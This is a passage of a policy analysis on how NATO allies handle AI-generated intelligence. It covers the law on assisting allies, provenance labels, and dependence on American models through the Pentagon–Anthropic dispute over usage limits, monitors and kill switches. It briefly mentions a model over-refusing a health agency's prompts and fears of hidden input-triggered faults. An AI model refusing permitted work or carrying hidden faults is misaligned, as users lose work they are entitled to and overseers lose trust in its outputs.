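Allies could end up relying on nearly the same model without ever agreeing to. ICDS describes American dominance of the AI industry and uneven adoption of AI by European members of NATO. Countries that lack their own models may buy similar American ones, and countries that use none may repeat their partners' assessments. Common documentation would at least let the commander detect this without requiring everyone to use the same software. If both reports listed the model and the images used, the staff could tell a second opinion from a copy.

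### The law on helping another state

International law limits some forms of cooperation, but it restricts states that supply intelligence more than those that receive it. Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, makes a state responsible for knowingly helping a partner break international law. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as part of customary law in 2007.

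Lawyers disagree about whether a state that helps another commit a wrongful act must intend to facilitate it or only know about it. The text of the International Law Commission's rule requires knowledge, but the Commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the act. In a 2016 paper for Chatham House, Harriet Moynihan argued that a state should not escape responsibility by deliberately avoiding evidence of what its partner is doing.

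Suppose a state sends intercepts to an ally, the ally's model uses them to pick a target, and the ally's aircraft hit a clinic. The strike may still be lawful, because an ally can take every feasible precaution and still hit the wrong target. The supplying state would be much easier to hold responsible if it knew that the ally routinely bombed whatever the model picked without verifying it. A government that never asks about its ally's procedures is harder to hold responsible, so the law can discourage states from asking questions they ought to ask. Moynihan's reading of the law would reduce the incentive not to ask, but only where there was already credible evidence of wrongdoing.

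Article 16 has little effect on bypass, because an ally does nothing unlawful by letting a model write a warning. British law on torture offers a closer comparison. In 2005 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that courts may not accept evidence that foreign officials obtained by torture. Several of the judges said ministers and police could still act on such information to prevent an attack. A country can therefore forbid a method absolutely and still use what a partner learns from it. Britain later wrote rules for its intelligence officers that cover receiving information as well as sending it. Officers must tell senior staff if they receive an unsolicited report that they believe came from a detainee whose treatment was unacceptable. A government could close the same kind of gap with a similar rule for advice that it believes an unchecked model produced, although the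 moral stakes are very different.

### The Ramstein ruling

In a ruling of 15 July 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered how much a state must do about an ally's conduct. Two Yemeni men who had lost relatives in an American drone strike in 2012 argued that Germany had to act because the United States relays drone signals through Ramstein, an American air base in western Germany. In 2019 a higher administrative court in Münster ordered the government to find out whether American drone operations using Ramstein complied with international law and, if necessary, to press Washington to comply. A federal court overturned that order in 2020, and the two men turned to the Constitutional Court.

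The plaintiffs lost, but the court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from an ally's actions. This duty applies only if the case has a sufficient connection to German state authority and there is a serious risk that the ally systematically violates international law meant to protect life. The judges found that the second condition was not met, so they did not decide whether Ramstein met the first. They also gave considerable weight to the German government's view of the law, as long as that view was defensible.

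For AI advice, the most important word in the standard is "systematically". Evidence that an ally's targeting staff regularly approved a model's choices without checking them, and regularly killed civilians as a result, might meet the standard, and a German court could then have to decide whether the government must act. A single strike on a clinic because of a model's mistake would not be enough. The ruling also would not protect a limit like the two-analyst rule when the ally's conduct was lawful.

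The ruling also gives governments a reason to keep records of what their partners do, because nobody can prove a pattern from isolated incidents. Those records could later embarrass the governments that keep them. Labeling a target as chosen by a model and unverified would help an analyst, but the label would also be evidence that the government knew this.

### Whether states withhold intelligence

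States can also protect a limit by refusing to share intelligence. In late 2025, two NATO members reportedly restricted what they shared with the United States, and a third set a condition for sharing.

CNN reported on 11 November 2025 that more than a month earlier Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. American forces had begun attacking such boats in September. Britain had long helped locate them so that the US Coast Guard could stop and search them, and British officials feared that the same intelligence would now help kill the crews. According to CNN, they believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit.

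The Dutch restriction covered more subjects but was less definite. The heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told *de Volkskrant* in October 2025 that they sometimes no longer shared information with the United States. They decided case by case and mentioned the risks of politicised intelligence and human rights violations. They also said that they still had good relations with their American counterparts and were working more closely with a group of European services.

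CNN reported that Canada continued to work with the Coast Guard but had told Washington it did not want its intelligence used to select boats for attack.

| Country | What it restricted | Known duration | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean | From about early October 2025; no announced end | No public retaliation |
| Netherlands | Some information, case by case | Reported in October 2025; open-ended | No public retaliation |
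| Canada | Use of its intelligence to target boats | Reported in November 2025; no announced end | No public retaliation |

The Dutch evidence is the strongest because the officials spoke on the record, while the British account came from unnamed sources. Britain does not comment on intelligence matters, and Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, called the report false. Even if the account was accurate, the restriction it described was narrow. Overton (2026), in *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes*, used defence ministry records to show that British personnel were on US Navy ships in the region during the strikes. Their presence does not prove that they helped with any strike, but it does show that Britain had not withdrawn from military cooperation there.

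The restriction also did not stop the campaign. AP's *US military says latest strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in the Caribbean* (2026) reported at least 235 deaths in 70 strikes by early October 2026, and most of those strikes came after the British pause became public. Britain may have kept its own intelligence out of them, which is all a national limit is normally meant to do.

These cases count against the claim that allies always give way to the most permissive partner, but they were easy cases. The information concerned drug boats far from Europe, the United States had other ways to find them, and Britain did not need the strikes to succeed. In a crisis on NATO's eastern border, a cautious ally would want more American intelligence and would have more to fear from a quarrel. Washington stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, during a dispute over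 peace talks. Rubio denied any suspension when Volodymyr Zelenskyy's remarks in October 2026 raised the subject again, according to Grenada Chronicle's *Rubio says there was no US pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2026). Allies cannot assume that withholding intelligence will always be free of consequences.

All three countries also restricted the intelligence they sent, but a country's limits on AI advice are bypassed through the intelligence it receives. No government is publicly known to have refused an ally's warning because a model wrote it. A refusal would be surprising, because ministers would find it hard to justify ignoring a true warning on procedural grounds.

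### Labels and conditions on use

A better remedy would be to accept the warning and ask for a record of where it came from. Lynch's questions suggest that this record should include the model and its version, the data it used, its documented assumptions and the confidence threshold at which it raised a flag. The cautious state would also want to know whether a person had compared the result with the original images.

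The threshold for flagging a build-up can greatly change what a warning means. The model in the earlier example flagged 90% of real preparations and 5% of harmless build-ups, so a flag meant a 15% chance of attack. If the ally set the same model to flag only the clearest cases, it might catch 60% of real preparations and 0.5% of harmless build-ups, and a flag would then mean a 55% chance. Ministers who read only "flagged by AI" could not know whether the chance of attack was 15% or 55%.

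NATO's intelligence staffs grade reports with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. A 1, the best grade, means that other, independent sources have confirmed the information. An official who gave a warning a 1 because two allies had sent it, without knowing that they used the same model, would be wrongly treating it as independently confirmed. A new version of a model has no record, so it should get an F for reliability, which means that its reliability cannot be judged. If the supplier updated the model every month, it might never get any other letter.

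Automatic citations, like those that NATO Allied Command Transformation describes for AIDA, help but are not enough. An officer can open and read the cited report, but the citations do not show whether a model in an ally's capital wrote it or whether two cited reports rest on the same satellite image.

Secrecy will limit what services put on a label, since naming an image's source could reveal what a satellite can see. Allies could partly avoid this by giving each image and each version of a model a random code, and listing on every report the codes of whatever went into it. A NATO analyst who saw the same two codes on reports from two countries would know that they were one warning, without learning which satellite or company was involved. The scheme would fail if a service left the codes off or someone retyped the report, and some services would worry that partners could work out a source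 from the pattern of codes. Even so, analysts would learn much more about what went into a report than they do from finished intelligence now.

Labels would also reduce the pressure to skip a check. Suppose a warning arrives six hours before an expected attack. Without a label, the two analysts spend four hours getting answers from the ally and one hour examining them, which leaves ministers one hour. If the ally has filed the model's documentation in peacetime and the report carries its codes and data, the analysts need only the hour for examination, and ministers have five hours. The ally would have to do this work before the crisis, when neither it nor its partners have much reason to treat it as urgent.

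Conditions on use are harder to enforce than labels. A supplier can set conditions under originator control, as Canada in effect did, and allies could adapt Oktenli's machine-readable declarations to attach those conditions to each report. Software can then keep a marked file out of a targeting tool, but an officer who has read the file will still know what it contained. If Canada told the Americans where a boat was and they attacked it an hour later, Canada would struggle to prove that they had relied on its information. That may be why Britain reportedly withheld such information altogether.

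A receiving state can set conditions for itself more easily. It could let ministers respond to an unchecked warning only with steps they can reverse, such as sending a surveillance aircraft or calling staff back from leave. Moving missile batteries or approving a strike would have to wait for the two analysts. The rule would let a government respond within minutes and still keep its limit for the most important decisions. Its weak point is deciding what counts as reversible, because a neighbour may treat even a raised alert as preparation for war, and ministers who are short of time will be tempted to count more actions as reversible.

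## Whether allies that depend on American AI can set their own terms

A government that sets conditions on allied intelligence may still need foreign software to examine that intelligence. American companies dominate the AI industry, so a cautious ally's analysts will often work with an American model. The ally can still restrict how its own officers use the model. For example, it can require two analysts to check a warning, and that rule works the same way whether the model is American or French.

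Dependence on American AI matters more when an ally's limit relies on the product itself. If a supplier trains a model to refuse certain requests and later removes that training, the ally cannot easily restore it. The ally also cannot inspect a model that runs on someone else's servers. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has produced unusually detailed evidence on both problems.

### Which safeguards an ally could replace

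The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. Separate safeguards monitor for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy that prohibits certain uses.

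Anthropic has less control over Claude Gov, the version for American national security agencies. Its monitor assigns each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy is only a contract term, because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model or enforce the policy technically.

| If the supplier drops | An ally could |
|---|---|
| The usage policy | Write the same rule into its own orders |
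| The monitor | Build its own, if it can record what its officers ask and what the model answers |
| The training | Retrain the model, if it has the skill and a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour |

Few allies could retrain a model themselves, so most would have to ask the supplier. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was in that position in 2025, when the commercial Claude refused some of its prompts and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. The agency wanted fewer refusals, but an ally that wanted more would depend on the company in the same way.

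### What Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

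Neither restriction covered ordinary military advice. By January 2026 the policy allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe’s AI Blind Spot* (2026) describes Claude suggesting target coordinates and prioritising strikes in the war with Iran while the dispute was under way. The terms Anthropic defended did not require people to check AI-ranked targets, even if an ally wanted that check.

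The surveillance restriction also protected only Americans. Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, notes that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. Allies that rely on an American company's ethics may find that its rules do not protect their own citizens.

### The government's response and the court cases

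On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage American systems, or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

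The government's main argument is that commanders and elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon phone them when it needed an exception to a restriction. A commander with ten minutes to act would have good reason to object. In court, government lawyers added that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate the way it evaluates hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

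On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, agreed with Anthropic that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. She found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down its models once they were on the Pentagon's systems. She also noted that, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael had written "we are very close here" about a new contract. The case was about the penalties, since both sides accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

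On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in a parallel case under a different law, voting two to one to uphold the designation and reject the claim of retaliation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering sabotage and similar manipulation, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

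Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that it had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

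If the September ruling stands, American companies can still accept stricter terms from an ally. But they could lose the Pentagon's business if they insist on similar terms with it, so they may prefer to offer every customer the same permissive contract.

### What the dispute did to allied users

Rosen warned in March that the designation could cause legal, operational and financial problems for NATO and Five Eyes partners that had built Anthropic's models into shared platforms. The partners might not know whether they could keep using the models, who would pay to remove them or how soon Washington would insist on their removal. Britain's defence ministry was exposed to these problems because it gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, which is also a Pentagon contractor.

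No allied force is publicly known to have lost access to Claude because of the designation. In April the trade outlet MeriTalk reported that contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. If so, Palantir could have continued to supply it to Britain.

An ally has more difficulty setting its own terms when it shares a platform with the United States. Suppose British testers spend three months checking a planning tool that runs on Claude, and the Pentagon then replaces Claude with another company's model. The tool would look the same to British officers, but the test results would apply to a model it no longer used. Britain would have to stop using the tool, test it again or let its officers use an untested model. A contract dispute in Washington could weaken an ally's testing rule even though neither government intended it.

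European governments said little about the dispute in public. The Heinrich Böll Foundation attributes this partly to their reluctance to strain the alliance further when Trump was threatening to leave it. The dispute did not require them to change any rule, so their silence did not erode their own limits, but it does suggest that they would hesitate to defend a supplier that kept strict ones.

### Who got the most capable models in 2026

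Washington can also decide whether allies get a model at all. In June 2026 the White House barred foreign nationals from using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. According to *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI* (Day, 2026), Anthropic responded that it would disable Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, for all customers. Developers in India lost access to both models overnight.

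Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). The recipients included some American companies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026).

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, soon after these changes. Stanciuc describes allies' frustration at Washington's swings between export controls and wider access. EU institutions had publicly demanded access to Mythos, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. Allies were expected to raise the matter informally, since it was barely on the official agenda. Washington still controlled access after the summit, and on 18 July *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that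 the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

No public evidence shows that Washington tied access to American AI to an ally's rules on military AI. The June ban applied to people because they were foreign, regardless of their governments' rules. Britain has the most detailed public testing rules of the five allies compared earlier, yet it was among the first to evaluate Mythos. This is weak evidence against such a link, since Britain's membership of Five Eyes may have mattered more than its rules. A licence condition or written refusal that mentioned an ally's restrictions would be much stronger evidence of a link than anything now public.

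Governments still have some reason to suspect a link between their access to American AI and the rules they set for it. In July 2025 Trump created a programme to export American AI to allies, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation says its explicit goal is to spread American governance models along with the technology. A ministry might soften a draft rule to stay in favour, even if no American official asked it to. That would be hard to detect, because the stricter draft would never become public.

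Unreliable access can also push officials to skip testing. Suppose an ally receives an American model that takes eight weeks to test, and fears that Washington may withdraw it at any time. Its cyber defenders will want to use the model at once to find flaws in their own networks. The government could allow that use immediately and still require the full test before the model advises commanders. But if its rule requires the same test for every use, officials may waive the test for all of them so that the defenders can use the model before it is withdrawn.

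### Britain's two partnerships

Britain has tried to strengthen its position by working with two partners. On 24 August 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, signed an agreement that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. Britain can train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and Ukraine gets support from Britain's AI industry and researchers. On 22 September Burnham announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) lists the partnership's aims as greater military interoperability, the use of AI for defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. The list does not include a common rule for checking AI advice.

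The agreement with Ukraine could help Britain set its own terms. British testers could try an American image-recognition model on battlefield pictures that its maker had never seen and measure how often it mistook a tractor for a missile launcher. Britain could also use the data to train its own smaller models for such tasks. But the data would not let Britain replace a large American language model, which takes far more computing power and other kinds of data to build. The labels in the data would also reflect Ukrainian decisions about what counts as a target, and British officials would need to compare those decisions with their own rules before using the labels.

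Cole and Wilkinson expect Britain to keep relying on American technology. They report that some policymakers fear deeper dependence on an untrustworthy ally, and that worries about a "kill switch" are circulating in Westminster.

### How a kill switch could work

How easily the United States could cut off British forces depends on where the model runs. If officers use it through an American company's cloud, the company could block their accounts within minutes, on its own initiative or on Washington's orders. Memorandum 11 restricts a supplier's ability to switch off models that American forces use, but it does not stop Washington from cutting off an ally.

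A copy on British servers would be safer. The evidence in the Anthropic case was that a deployed model does not change or degrade by itself and that the company cannot access it. If British contracts gave the same protection, Britain would still be technically able to use the model after a quarrel, though it might lose the legal right to do so. It would also lose later versions, and within a year its copy might be well behind an enemy's models.

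An ally that keeps its own copy of a model at home also has to monitor how it is used, because the supplier can't apply its safeguards to that copy. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly keeps its models in the cloud and places the company's security-cleared engineers inside the department, according to Rosen. A similar arrangement with an ally might help OpenAI notice a forbidden use, but it would also make the ally easier to cut off.

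Satellite communications have already raised similar worries. The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare* (2026) describes concern over restrictions on access to Starshield, the military counterpart of SpaceX's Starlink network. A lost satellite link is obvious at once, but if a supplier quietly replaced a cloud model with a less careful one, the advice would keep arriving and might look just as good.

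### What mandatory testing could catch

Cole and Wilkinson urge the British government to invest in safeguards, such as mandatory testing and transparency about how the armed forces use AI, and to help shape international rules. As one example of the danger, they cite the American strike on the Iranian school, where an algorithm reportedly identified the target.

JSP 936 already requires British teams to test AI, but the defence ministry issued the directive and can change it. Parliament could make testing mandatory by law, and a government that wanted to drop the requirement would then have to do so in public. If the ministry also published the number of tests it waived each year, members of parliament could see whether it was still enforcing the rule.

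A buyer can learn a lot about a model without looking inside it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before operational use, without supervision from Anthropic. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with a baseline and with people's answers. Britain could do the same with its own tasks, such as ranking targets from a past exercise.

Such a test finds common faults more easily than rare ones. If a model answers 3,000 representative questions without a serious mistake, testers can be about 95% confident that it makes fewer than one such mistake per 1,000 questions. Officers who ask it 5,000 questions a day could still get up to five seriously wrong answers daily. The estimate holds only if the test questions resemble the real ones. The test would probably miss a hidden fault that appeared only when a report mentioned a particular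 town.

The American government has argued that a model's opacity can prevent the Pentagon from evaluating it well enough to trust it. If that is right, a smaller ally with less access is in a worse position. However, the government made that argument to defend a penalty, and Judge Lin noted that its record did not explain why testing before deployment would be insufficient. Testing is valuable, but a person still needs to check decisions that are hard to reverse.

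### What France and Germany gain and lose

The Pentagon dealt with its dependence on one AI company by adding suppliers. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, Anthropic was the only company approved for classified military use until the Pentagon signed classified deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. An ally can protect itself from one company's decisions in the same way. But if all its suppliers are American, a single order from Washington could affect them all.

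France has gone furthest in avoiding dependence on American AI, with its Arcadia command system and with Mistral, which Constantin reports has been building defence models. A French ministry that controls its command software can decide when to update it and add a human check without asking an American company. But it must also pay on its own for development costs that Maven's users share, and keep Arcadia compatible with its allies' systems.

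Germany has so far mostly refused to adopt Palantir's software. By not giving the company a contract, its military has avoided tying its procedures to software it may later want to stop using. But it has also gained less experience with MSS NATO, the system NATO's headquarters use, and German officers posted there work with it anyway. The refusal therefore protects Germany's national headquarters more than its part in allied planning. Neither government has published figures showing whether its choice made its forces slower or its advice more reliable.

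ICDS recommends an entire European AI ecosystem, which would take a much larger effort through both national and joint programmes. Its main purpose would be to give European allies advanced models that can coordinate operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace without the United States. The ecosystem would need European chips and data centres as well as models, because a French model that ran on American chips in an American company's data centre would still give Washington two ways to interrupt it.

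Such an ecosystem would take years to build, and until then European models may be weaker than American ones. Weaker models would make more mistakes, which could make human checks more necessary. In an emergency, a government might also be tempted to use a better American model before anyone had tested it.

### Whether European suppliers would be stricter

European ownership would not bring stricter limits by itself. Because the AI Act exempts military uses, a European company that refused one would have only its contract to rely on, as Constantin points out, with no regulator to appeal to. European governments could also demand the same freedom as the Pentagon, and ICDS's call for faster deployment shows that the wish for speed is not only American.

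The Heinrich Böll Foundation wants the EU to review the exemption and consider overseeing military AI throughout a system's life, including any later move into civilian use. Goutbeek argues in *The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for opposing killer robots* that American assurances cannot keep Europeans safe without international commitments and ways to verify them. Both proposals would also apply to European products, and they would do more to support strict limits than changing suppliers would.

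A European supplier could still make limits easier to enforce. Its home government could require it to keep records or let official testers examine the model's weights. A defence ministry might also be one of the supplier's largest customers, which would give it more influence than it would have over an American company that sells mainly to the Pentagon and private business.

Allies could gain some of that influence by buying together, even from an American company. Suppose a supplier would charge €20 million a year to maintain a version that records every ranking and holds it until two people approve. An ally with a contract of €50 million a year would pay 40% more if it covered that charge alone. If ten such allies split the charge, each would pay an extra €2 million, or 4%. They would first have to agree on what the version should do, and an American supplier would still be subject to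 American export controls.

Buying within Europe could also shift an ally's dependence from the United States to another European country. A Dutch headquarters that used a French model would need French permission for exports and updates, and the French government has published fewer rules on AI advice than the British government has. The Dutch might find the French government more predictable than the American one, but they would still have to write their own limit and get the access needed to enforce it.
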